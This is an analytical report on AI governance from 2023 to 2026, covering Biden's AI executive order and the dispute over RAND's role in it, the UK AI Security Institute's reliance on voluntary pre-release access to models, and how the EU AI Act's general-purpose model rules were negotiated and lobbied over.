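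Critics outside government raised opposing objections. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argued that Biden had overreached by using the Defense Production Act to regulate AI. Past presidents had used the act for concrete problems of supply and production, and the center argued that neither this history nor the act's wording allowed Biden's use of it. Triolo and Perera (2023), in *White House Lays Down Marker with Executive Order on AI*, an analysis for a consultancy, found the order sweeping in scope but short on concrete measures.

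These criticisms can be reconciled. Most of the order instructed federal agencies to study AI, write guidance or use the technology responsibly, and Axios' *AI+* (2024) observed that it largely did not aim to regulate private companies. The Mercatus objection concerned the few provisions that did. The legal question mattered a great deal for those provisions, because without the act the government would have had to go back to asking companies for reports.

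### Hiring, RAND and the funded fellows

Biden made it federal policy to attract, keep and train AI specialists and to make it easier for them to join the government. Elizabeth Kelly, who had helped with the order, left the White House to run the AI Safety Institute, and Buchanan said in June 2024 that the institute had hired "some top technical talent". In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a talk that December, he said agencies had completed all of the order's tasks on time. He also said the government was short of expertise because private companies paid for frontier AI, whereas the government had paid for the development of nuclear weapons, radar and the early internet, and so had understood them.

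Because the government relied on outsiders, critics asked who was advising it. In September 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, accusing RAND of having an "outsized role" in drafting the order, particularly the section with the reporting duties (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, and claimed that the order adopted all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had given Congress in September 2023.

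Cruz pointed to personal and financial ties between this work and the companies. Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, and Tasha McCauley, a RAND scientist, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for AI work. It also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed AI staff in federal agencies and think tanks. Matheny sat on Horizon's board. Cruz believed the order protected established AI companies, and he made it part of a broader accusation that the administration wanted to censor speech.

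According to Cruz, Matheny had openly said that RAND helped, while a RAND spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. So the dispute is over how much RAND wrote. The order's similarity to Alstott's testimony does not settle it, because the White House could have found similar ideas in several places. By the time Alstott testified, Altman had proposed a compute trigger, Smith had proposed customer checks, and "Frontier AI Regulation" had recommended reporting duties.

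Cruz was also wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. Its money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz did have a financial connection to the industry, as a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. But the reporting duties fell on the developers of the largest models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and not on small companies below the threshold. To show capture in Wei and colleagues' sense, Cruz would have needed evidence that RAND's influence produced a rule that harmed the public. The connections he listed are a good reason to look for such evidence, but they do not provide it.

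The argument over fellows resembled the earlier one over Eric Schmidt's money, but the pay arrangements could differ. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used public records to trace Buchanan's appointment. Matheny, who served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, had brought him in from Georgetown University under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Buchanan's research centre at Georgetown had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, but the government covered his pay while he worked for Biden by reimbursing Georgetown for his salary each month.

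Cruz had complained in letters to federal agencies that borrowed AI staff might serve their organisations' funders rather than the public. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had answered only to Biden and his senior aides. He added that President Donald Trump had used the same hiring law for AI experts. The newspaper's main example of a policy that suited Anthropic was the restriction on chip exports to China, which Buchanan had helped design. That is weak evidence of influence, because the Biden administration had imposed chip controls before ChatGPT came out, and the Anthropic letter that the newspaper cited dates from 2025. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

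There was less movement in the other direction. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*, a critical look back, found that most of the administration's leading AI officials went on to universities and think tanks, while some joined the AI industry.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the White House text, and applied each to all 16 signatories. A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

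The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta both got 67, and Apple, the last to sign, got 13.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven scores of zero. They averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outside reports of flaws, which is odd, since a company that offers a bounty has good reason to advertise it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing information with governments, because they had signed agreements that gave the AI Safety Institute access to their models. Every company reported its models' capabilities, though Wang and colleagues note that market forces encourage this anyway.

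A company could keep its word and still score low. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything about their models, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. A zero on weight security could mean that a company protected its weights poorly or that it did not disclose how it protected them. Some signatories also did little model development, so that commitment barely applied to them. Scores could also be higher because a commitment did not apply. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but only eight of the sixteen made models that produced either.

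The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41 per cent, but the commitments were written for large developers like the members, some of which had tested models and published reports before signing. Measuring the effect of the commitments would require knowing what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role, and include public reports on what changed.

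### Revocation

Trump campaigned on repealing the order. In December 2024 Axios suggested that he might end up rebranding it instead, because agencies would have carried out much of it before he took office. Buchanan expected "far more continuity than not", particularly on infrastructure, national security and competition with China.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through a general order against what he called harmful executive actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed a replacement on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The instruction requiring safety reports from developers had lasted less than fifteen months. Nobody withdrew the July 2023 commitments, which the companies had said would last until regulations on substantially the same issues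 came into force.

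## Britain's testing institute and its missing law, 2023 to 2026

Biden's order made companies report the results of their own safety tests. The British government wanted to test models itself before companies released them. It never passed a law requiring companies to hand over their models, so its testing institute depended on their voluntary cooperation from the start.

### From white paper to taskforce

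In a March 2023 white paper, ministers proposed to leave AI to the regulators that already supervised each sector. A central team would watch for new risks and advise the regulators. A month later Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a taskforce on advanced AI, with an initial £100 million. It was called first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023 the government made it a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute.

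On 28 November, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, had to explain the change of direction to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee, which was studying large language models. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he accepted that the white paper's tone had favoured innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety", but denied that its content had.

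Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official responsible for AI regulation, told a Lords committee that advice from the AI Council, the government's outside advisory panel, had helped drive the decision to set up a taskforce. By then the government had disbanded the council. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, found it strange that the government had let people think the council had failed to warn it about language models. Camrose said it would be unfair to conclude that the council had failed. He said it was disbanded because its members' terms had ended and because planning work around quarterly meetings made the department too slow. Ministers would now consult a pool of experts as needed. This is quicker, but it makes outside influence harder to trace, because ministers choose whom to call and the pool has no joint advice to publish.

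Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and then the institute. The taskforce's research team formed the institute's initial core. The government planned to add technical specialists, some on loan from AI companies and civil society groups, according to its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The Lords committee had asked Hogarth how he managed conflicts of interest, and in late November Stowell was still discussing the matter with the department's most senior civil servant. The institute also kept close ties to Downing Street. Jade Leung later served as both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

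Camrose put the institute's budget at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total, provided that the institute kept proving its worth. Most of the money would go on people, and the rest on computing and secure premises. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, had believed that the budget was £100 million a year. It seems to have stayed near Camrose's figure. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the institute's American counterpart received about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million.

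The institute also got priority access to a £300 million network of public supercomputers, including new machines in Bristol and Cambridge. The network would increase Britain's public computing capacity for AI thirtyfold, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. This access was useful for research, but the institute could not examine an unreleased model unless its developer agreed.

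### What the companies promised

Sunak announced the first promise at London Tech Week in June 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). "Early" suggests access before public release, but "priority" could mean only a fast connection to a model already on sale, and under this wording a company could choose which to provide.

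By November the government had dropped the word "early". In its founding paper for the institute, it said that companies had promised the taskforce "priority access" and that it would seek access for the institute too, so the institute opened without a firm promise of access.

On the day the institute opened, Sunak closed an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He announced that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Those present agreed that responsibility for safety was shared, above all between the companies that develop advanced systems and those that deploy them, and that governments should share test results with other countries where companies would deploy a model, if they could do so safely.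 Sunak's announcement was the first promise to refer clearly to unreleased models, but "work together" is vague, and he did not say which models the promise covered or how long testers would have with them.

Seven company leaders supplied statements for the institute's launch, but none promised to hand over an unreleased model. Sam Altman said he looked forward to working with the institute, Dario Amodei of Anthropic to "partnering closely" with it, and Nick Clegg of Meta to helping it develop benchmarks.

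Camrose went much further less than four weeks later, telling the Lords that the largest laboratories had all "agreed to hand over their safety plans and models to us for evaluation", and that they had done this for no other country. No Chinese company had signed up with Britain. Ministers were describing the promise in firmer terms than the companies had used in public, which made a dispute likely.

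### The 2024 dispute over access

In early 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta wanted to know how long tests would take and what would happen if testers found a danger. According to a summary in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, the institute had begun testing existing models and had access to at least one unreleased model, Google's Gemini Ultra. No policy stopped a company from releasing a model that the institute had found risky.

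That spring Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the institute before release. Only Google DeepMind, based in London, had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model open to the public, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

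Clark had a point. If a company is still changing a model in the last weeks before launch, testers must either examine an unfinished version or ask the company to wait. Waiting puts the company at a disadvantage when a competitor is about to release its own model. But Google had managed it, so the difficulty could be overcome.

Whether the other companies broke their word depends on which promise they are held to. OpenAI and Anthropic could meet the June wording by giving the institute good access after release. They and Meta fell short of what Sunak announced at Bletchley, but his terms were too imprecise to show exactly when a company was in breach. *Safety first?*, an analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies how AI and data affect society, said the voluntary agreements were "fraying".

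British officials had defended these agreements as the quickest option. Greenhalgh told the Lords that the institute could start at once without waiting for a law. In the same session, the Bishop of Leeds asked what would happen if a company ignored the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that if the company had broken no existing rule, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate quickly. By that reasoning, the dispute strengthened the case for a law, because a company that withholds its model has refused even earlier, before the institute can make suggestions about it.

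Access improved, but unevenly. In March 2025 Google, the one company that had cooperated in 2024, released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Time later reported that the institute had not received the model before release. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had shared it with the institute. British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed a letter asking Google to clarify its commitment to the safety promises that companies had made in Seoul in 2024. In September 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relationships with the testing bodies, and Google DeepMind as worrying civil society groups.

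### Why access limits what a test can show

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, divides outside testers' access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. Broadly, a black-box tester can only type in questions and read the answers, as a customer does. If the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a safety filter has blocked the answer. A grey-box tester gets something more, such as a version of the model without the filters. A white-box tester can examine the model's weights and retrain it to see what it can be made to do. White-box access is the most informative but also the hardest to get, because companies guard their weights closely. RUSI recommends that security concerns should not stop tests that matter for safety.

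Time matters as well. In April 2026 the institute published a test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first model to finish its simulated attack on a computer network. The attack had 32 steps, and the model completed it in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Suppose that the model's true success rate was 30 per cent and that each attempt was independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is then:

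0.7^*n*

Testers would have had a 70 per cent chance of missing the ability with one attempt, 34 per cent with three and about 3 per cent with ten. Although one success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, a failure in a hurried test is only weak evidence that it can't.

The British government acknowledged much of this when it founded the institute. It warned that testers can underestimate a model's abilities and may be unable to confirm that its safeguards work, so the institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. The Ada Lovelace Institute added that laboratory tests cannot reveal everything about a model.

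The date of a test also determines what anyone can do about the result. Before release, a company can delay the launch, retrain the model or strengthen its filters. After release, it can still change a model that customers use through its own service, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

### The law that ministers kept promising

Camrose told the Lords that he had no objection in principle to legislation and suspected that binding requirements would "inevitably" come. But he wanted evidence first, and he said that nobody anywhere yet had enough on frontier AI. The government again put off binding rules in 2024, when it responded to the consultation on its white paper. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when a technology changes every few months, but the evidence had to come largely from tests that companies were free to refuse.

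In *Governance of AI* (2024), the Commons science committee welcomed a government plan to check whether existing regulators needed new powers, and asked the next government to make this a priority. Labour, which formed that government, had promised in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) recalled.

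Labour won the July 2024 election and repeated the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme. More than a year later it had not even published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had warned that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, but by September 2025 he was telling business leaders how AI could cut red tape. Liz Kendall then replaced him. In December her department said existing law already covered AI (City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*).

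Camrose, by then out of office and campaigning under his own name, Jonathan Berry, had moved in the opposite direction. He wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models. Companies would have to test these models and fit them with off switches.

There were many proposals for a bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommended a narrow law on frontier safety that built on the companies' existing commitments. Parliament would leave technical details such as thresholds and model access to expert bodies, which could update them. The think tank opposed making the testing institute the regulator because it feared that companies and others would stop trusting the institute as an independent technical body. By contrast, a YouGov poll reported by City AM found that three-quarters of the public wanted the institute to have legal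 powers.

### Did the companies hold the law back?

In June 2023 Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* that all the major laboratories were pushing for some regulation, though it was unclear how much they wanted or who should bear the burden. By 2025 Hersey saw the laboratories' support for voluntary testing as part of an effort to prevent strict rules in Britain and America. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told City AM that AI companies were lobbying governments to stall regulation, claiming that it would crush innovation.

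Stowell had asked Camrose in November 2023 how he would avoid regulatory capture. He treated it as a question about competition, saying that new companies must be able to succeed and that the big developers had dominated the guest list at Bletchley only because they were closest to producing frontier models. He did not discuss the other kind of capture in Wei and colleagues' definition, in which companies get rules weakened or blocked. That kind was more relevant to Britain, which had no licence to keep newcomers out.

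In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) argued that AI had already "captured Westminster". He interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, most of them anonymously, and found that an act of Parliament contained text written by a language model. His reporting is good evidence that the British state has come to depend on AI companies' products, but much weaker evidence that the companies stopped a bill.

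The delay has other plausible explanations. The LabourList article, which called for a ban on superintelligence, blamed competing priorities. Ministers hoped that AI would bring economic growth, and the Trump administration opposed strict regulation. The voluntary system may also have contributed to the delay, even without lobbying, because a minister who needs companies to hand over their models has a reason not to annoy them with a law they dislike. Camrose said one advantage of voluntary testing was that it "brings the industry with us".

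In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel companies to give access to their models, set conditions for release and step in when harm occurred. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarised the group's argument that the testing institute had world-class technical skills but relied on voluntary cooperation, and that its work had no connection to regulatory action. This objection does not depend on anyone's motives, since a company that disagreed with the result of even a perfect test would not have to act on it.

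### Access and the law in late 2026

That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation might eventually play a part. He added that the institute already received recent frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had not let the institute test it first, although comparable American organisations had received access. The newspaper called this the first time the institute had missed a major model before launch. That claim is wrong if Politico and Time were correct about Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it suggests that people had come to take access for granted. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The government replied that it still worked closely with the company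 and that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from the British until American authorities had tested them. A British law would not easily have solved this, because if Britain demanded a model that Washington wanted to hold back, the company could release it late in Britain or not at all.

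Access returned within weeks, and on 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was again testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). He also planned to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech covered in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

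Parliament was growing impatient for an AI law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to support it. The government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government backing. Parliament's human rights committee separately called for a new AI bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

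The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, set out the most detailed plan. The committee of MPs found that Britain still had no legal framework for frontier AI safety, and identified ten gaps. Voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that the institute would see a model before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act when the institute and a company disagreed about safety. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the inquiry, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, noted that the companies used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

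The committee wanted a bill in the next parliamentary session. Like the Tony Blair Institute, it wanted to keep testing separate from regulation. A new regulator could demand independent checks, pause risky training and block a release, while the testing institute supplied technical evidence. The MPs acknowledged that developers in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, make most of the leading models, and also proposed an international convention.

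When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions helped change that, as did a warning from the institute's directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The compact would aim, among other things, to let independent experts check how developers manage their risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In the meantime he asked the companies to be open about those risks and offered them the institute's help in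 evaluating their models, though they were still free to decline it.

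## The EU AI Act and the rules for general-purpose models, 2021 to 2026

The European Union passed an AI law while British ministers kept postponing one. The AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024 and gave developers of general-purpose models binding duties. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had left such models out of its April 2021 proposal. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that lawmakers added them when generative AI spread. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments meet, had to agree on the final text, and companies lobbied all three institutions.

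### A law about uses

The Commission's proposal regulated AI by how it was used, banning a few uses outright and attaching most duties to "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that puts it on the market) would have to write technical documentation, set up a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the law's requirements. People would also have to be able to oversee the system and stop it.

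The European Parliament's *AI act*, which prints the Commission's wording beside Parliament's amendments, sets out who would have borne these duties. A business that sold a high-risk system under its own name counted as the provider. If a recruitment firm had built a screening tool on GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, the firm would have been responsible for the tool and OpenAI would have had very few duties. The firm would have been responsible even for flaws it could not see or repair, because it could not inspect GPT-3's training data or retrain the model.

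Some drafts of the Act moved toward treating general-purpose systems as high-risk whatever their use, which would have been one way to close this gap.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

OpenAI staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described the meeting from official records that Time magazine obtained under freedom of information rules. The three employees at the meeting worried that the law would class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that they did not explain what good regulation would look like.

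In September the company sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper. It argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It made four requests:

- keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk class unless someone puts them to a high-risk use;
- drop an amendment that would have put text and image generators in that class if people could mistake their output for authentic human work;
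- let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for a long official assessment;
- exempt minor tasks in education and employment, such as drafting a job description, or exam questions that a teacher then checks.

OpenAI also listed its own safeguards and called its approach "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read this as "trust us to self-regulate". He found it confusing that the company asked politicians for regulation but refused to let its existing practices become a legal minimum.

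The white paper is more consistent with Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023 than Leufer's complaint suggests, because the licences Altman proposed would not have covered the products OpenAI was already selling either. But those licences were only an idea, whereas the EU was negotiating a law that would soon apply to GPT-3's successors.

This put OpenAI in agreement with Google and Microsoft, which wanted the strictest duties to fall on businesses that chose to use a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose.

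Altman was blunter in public, telling reporters in London in May 2023 that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat, saying that the company had no plans to leave. The threat does not seem to have deterred Parliament, which voted for duties on model developers three weeks after his remarks.

### Parliament's rules for foundation models

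Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*). MEPs Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei led Parliament's side of the negotiations. Parliament's text regulated foundation models themselves, regardless of how they were used. It defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*.

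A new article, 28b, listed what the developer of such a model had to do before putting it on the market. It had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document any that remained;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, tested with the help of independent experts;
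- measure the model's energy use and, once standards existed, reduce it;
- give downstream businesses the documentation they needed to meet their own duties, and keep it available to authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

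Some of these duties would have been hard to meet. Interpretability means that people can work out why a model gave a particular answer, and corrigibility means that they can correct the model or switch it off without it resisting. Researchers had no agreed way to measure either in a large language model, so much would have depended on what regulators accepted as "appropriate". The duties also applied to every foundation model, including any that a small team released for free under an open-source licence. But Parliament did try to protect small companies elsewhere in the text, by voiding unfair contract terms that large suppliers had imposed on them.

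### The objection from Paris, Berlin and Rome

By autumn the negotiators were moving towards a graduated system with stricter duties for more powerful models. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* describes one proposal in which only the Commission would enforce certain duties for models. The Commission could demand access to a model, and internal or external testers would attack "high-impact" models.

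In November France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct in a joint paper. This meant that companies of any size could choose whether to join, but the commitments would bind those that did, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. There would be no sanctions at first, as Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported. Companies would publish data sheets about their models, including the intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would write guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

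The three governments argued that the danger comes from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. IBM had likewise asked American senators to regulate uses rather than the technology. This argument is reasonable when the risk depends on the setting, but it works less well for risks that arise before any business has chosen an application. If a model can help someone write malicious software, no downstream business has declared a high-risk use, and only the developer can test for that ability and reduce it. The same is true of a flaw that thousands of products inherit from one model.

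The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal to pressure from the countries' own AI companies and warned that it could jeopardise the whole Act. The best known were Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, whose leaders publicly argued for regulating products rather than models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral. Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch has close ties to President Emmanuel Macron, according to a political scientist quoted in TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026).

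The governments' paper closely matches the companies' arguments, but that does not show who persuaded whom. France and Germany wanted European competitors to OpenAI and Google, so they would have had reason to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha even if neither company had lobbied. Late that month, AI experts wrote to the German government that leaving foundation models out of the Act would be a historic failure.

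### The December 2023 compromise

The Commission offered a text that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and the negotiators reached a political agreement in December. The European Parliament approved the final Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its record of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
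|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A high-risk use | Any foundation model | Signing a code of conduct | Any general-purpose model, with extra duties for "systemic risk" |
| Testing and reducing risks | High-risk systems only | Every foundation model | As the code provides | Models with systemic risk only |
| What the public learns about a model | Nothing specific to models | A database entry and a summary of copyrighted training data | Data sheets with intended uses and bias results | A summary of training content |
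| Who enforces | National authorities | National authorities, with an independent EU office to coordinate them | A European body that writes guidelines | The Commission |
| Largest fine for breaking the model rules | None specific to models | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million | None at first | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), Bommasani, Hau and colleagues at Stanford University counted 25 requirements in the final rules. Most make developers give information to governments or to businesses that build on their models. Every developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The summary is the only information that the rules require developers to make public. A developer whose model poses a systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents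 and protect the model against cyberattacks.

A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order of October 2023. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros. Under the official text of *Article 51*, published by the Commission, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can consider test results and the number of users, among other things. The Commission must also update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, but the figure was still 10^25 in July 2026.

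Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, Bommasani and colleagues found eight models above the threshold in August 2024. Inflection had two, and OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance and Mistral had one each. No Anthropic model was on the list. Claude 3 had come out that spring, but outsiders presumably had no reliable estimate of the computing power used to train it.

### Who got what they asked for

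Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an association of civil rights groups, said of OpenAI that "they got what they asked for". She was commenting on Parliament's position of June 2023, six months before negotiations on the Act ended.

| Request | Result in the final Act | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no automatic high-risk label for general-purpose systems | Granted, but models got duties of their own | The 2021 proposal already classed systems by use |
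| OpenAI: drop the amendment on authentic-looking text and images | Granted; generated content needs a marking instead | The amendment would have covered many harmless uses |
| OpenAI: quick safety updates | Largely granted for models, since the Act requires no official approval before release | A new regulator could not have checked every update |
| OpenAI: exempt minor tasks in education and employment | Largely granted | Schools and employers of every size benefit too |
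| Google and Microsoft: put the duties on businesses that apply AI | Half granted: those businesses bear the high-risk duties, and developers bear the model duties | The 2021 proposal took the same approach |
| Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments: no binding model rules | Refused, though most models got off lightly | Independent researchers had also recommended tiers |

OpenAI did well on the details of the Act, and its white paper arrived early enough to have influenced them. Leufer said that the exemption for minor tasks, which legislators added after OpenAI had raised the subject, "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". That sequence is the best evidence of the paper's influence, but it does not show that the paper caused the change. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers and had supported the separate category for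 foundation models that Parliament later adopted. OpenAI had more duties under that category than it would have had under the 2021 proposal.

The European developers lost on the main point, since the Act's model rules are binding and carry higher fines than Parliament had wanted. Mistral's largest model also exceeded the systemic-risk threshold. The developers did gain from narrower duties for models below the threshold and from a partial exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. The three governments had wanted the rules to start without sanctions, and in practice they did, because the model duties began in August 2025 but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Legislators had a reason for that gap apart from the companies' wishes, since a new regulator needs time to hire staff.

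Bommasani and colleagues noted that Parliament had emphasised disclosure to the public, but under the compromise in the final Act, most information goes to officials and business customers. The Act also gives independent researchers no right of access to models. Even the three governments' paper would have had companies publish the results of bias studies.

### The AI Office

In its 2023 position, Parliament called for an independent AI Office, accountable to Parliament and the Council, that would advise national authorities and coordinate their investigations, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The actual AI Office is part of the Commission, which makes it less independent than Parliament's version, but it has more power because it supervises model developers directly. It also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own model and AI systems inside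 the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities oversee most other AI systems.

The Office has more than 140 staff and a panel of 60 scientists to advise them, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that an advisory forum of companies and civil society groups held only its second meeting in November 2026, more than two years after the Act took effect.

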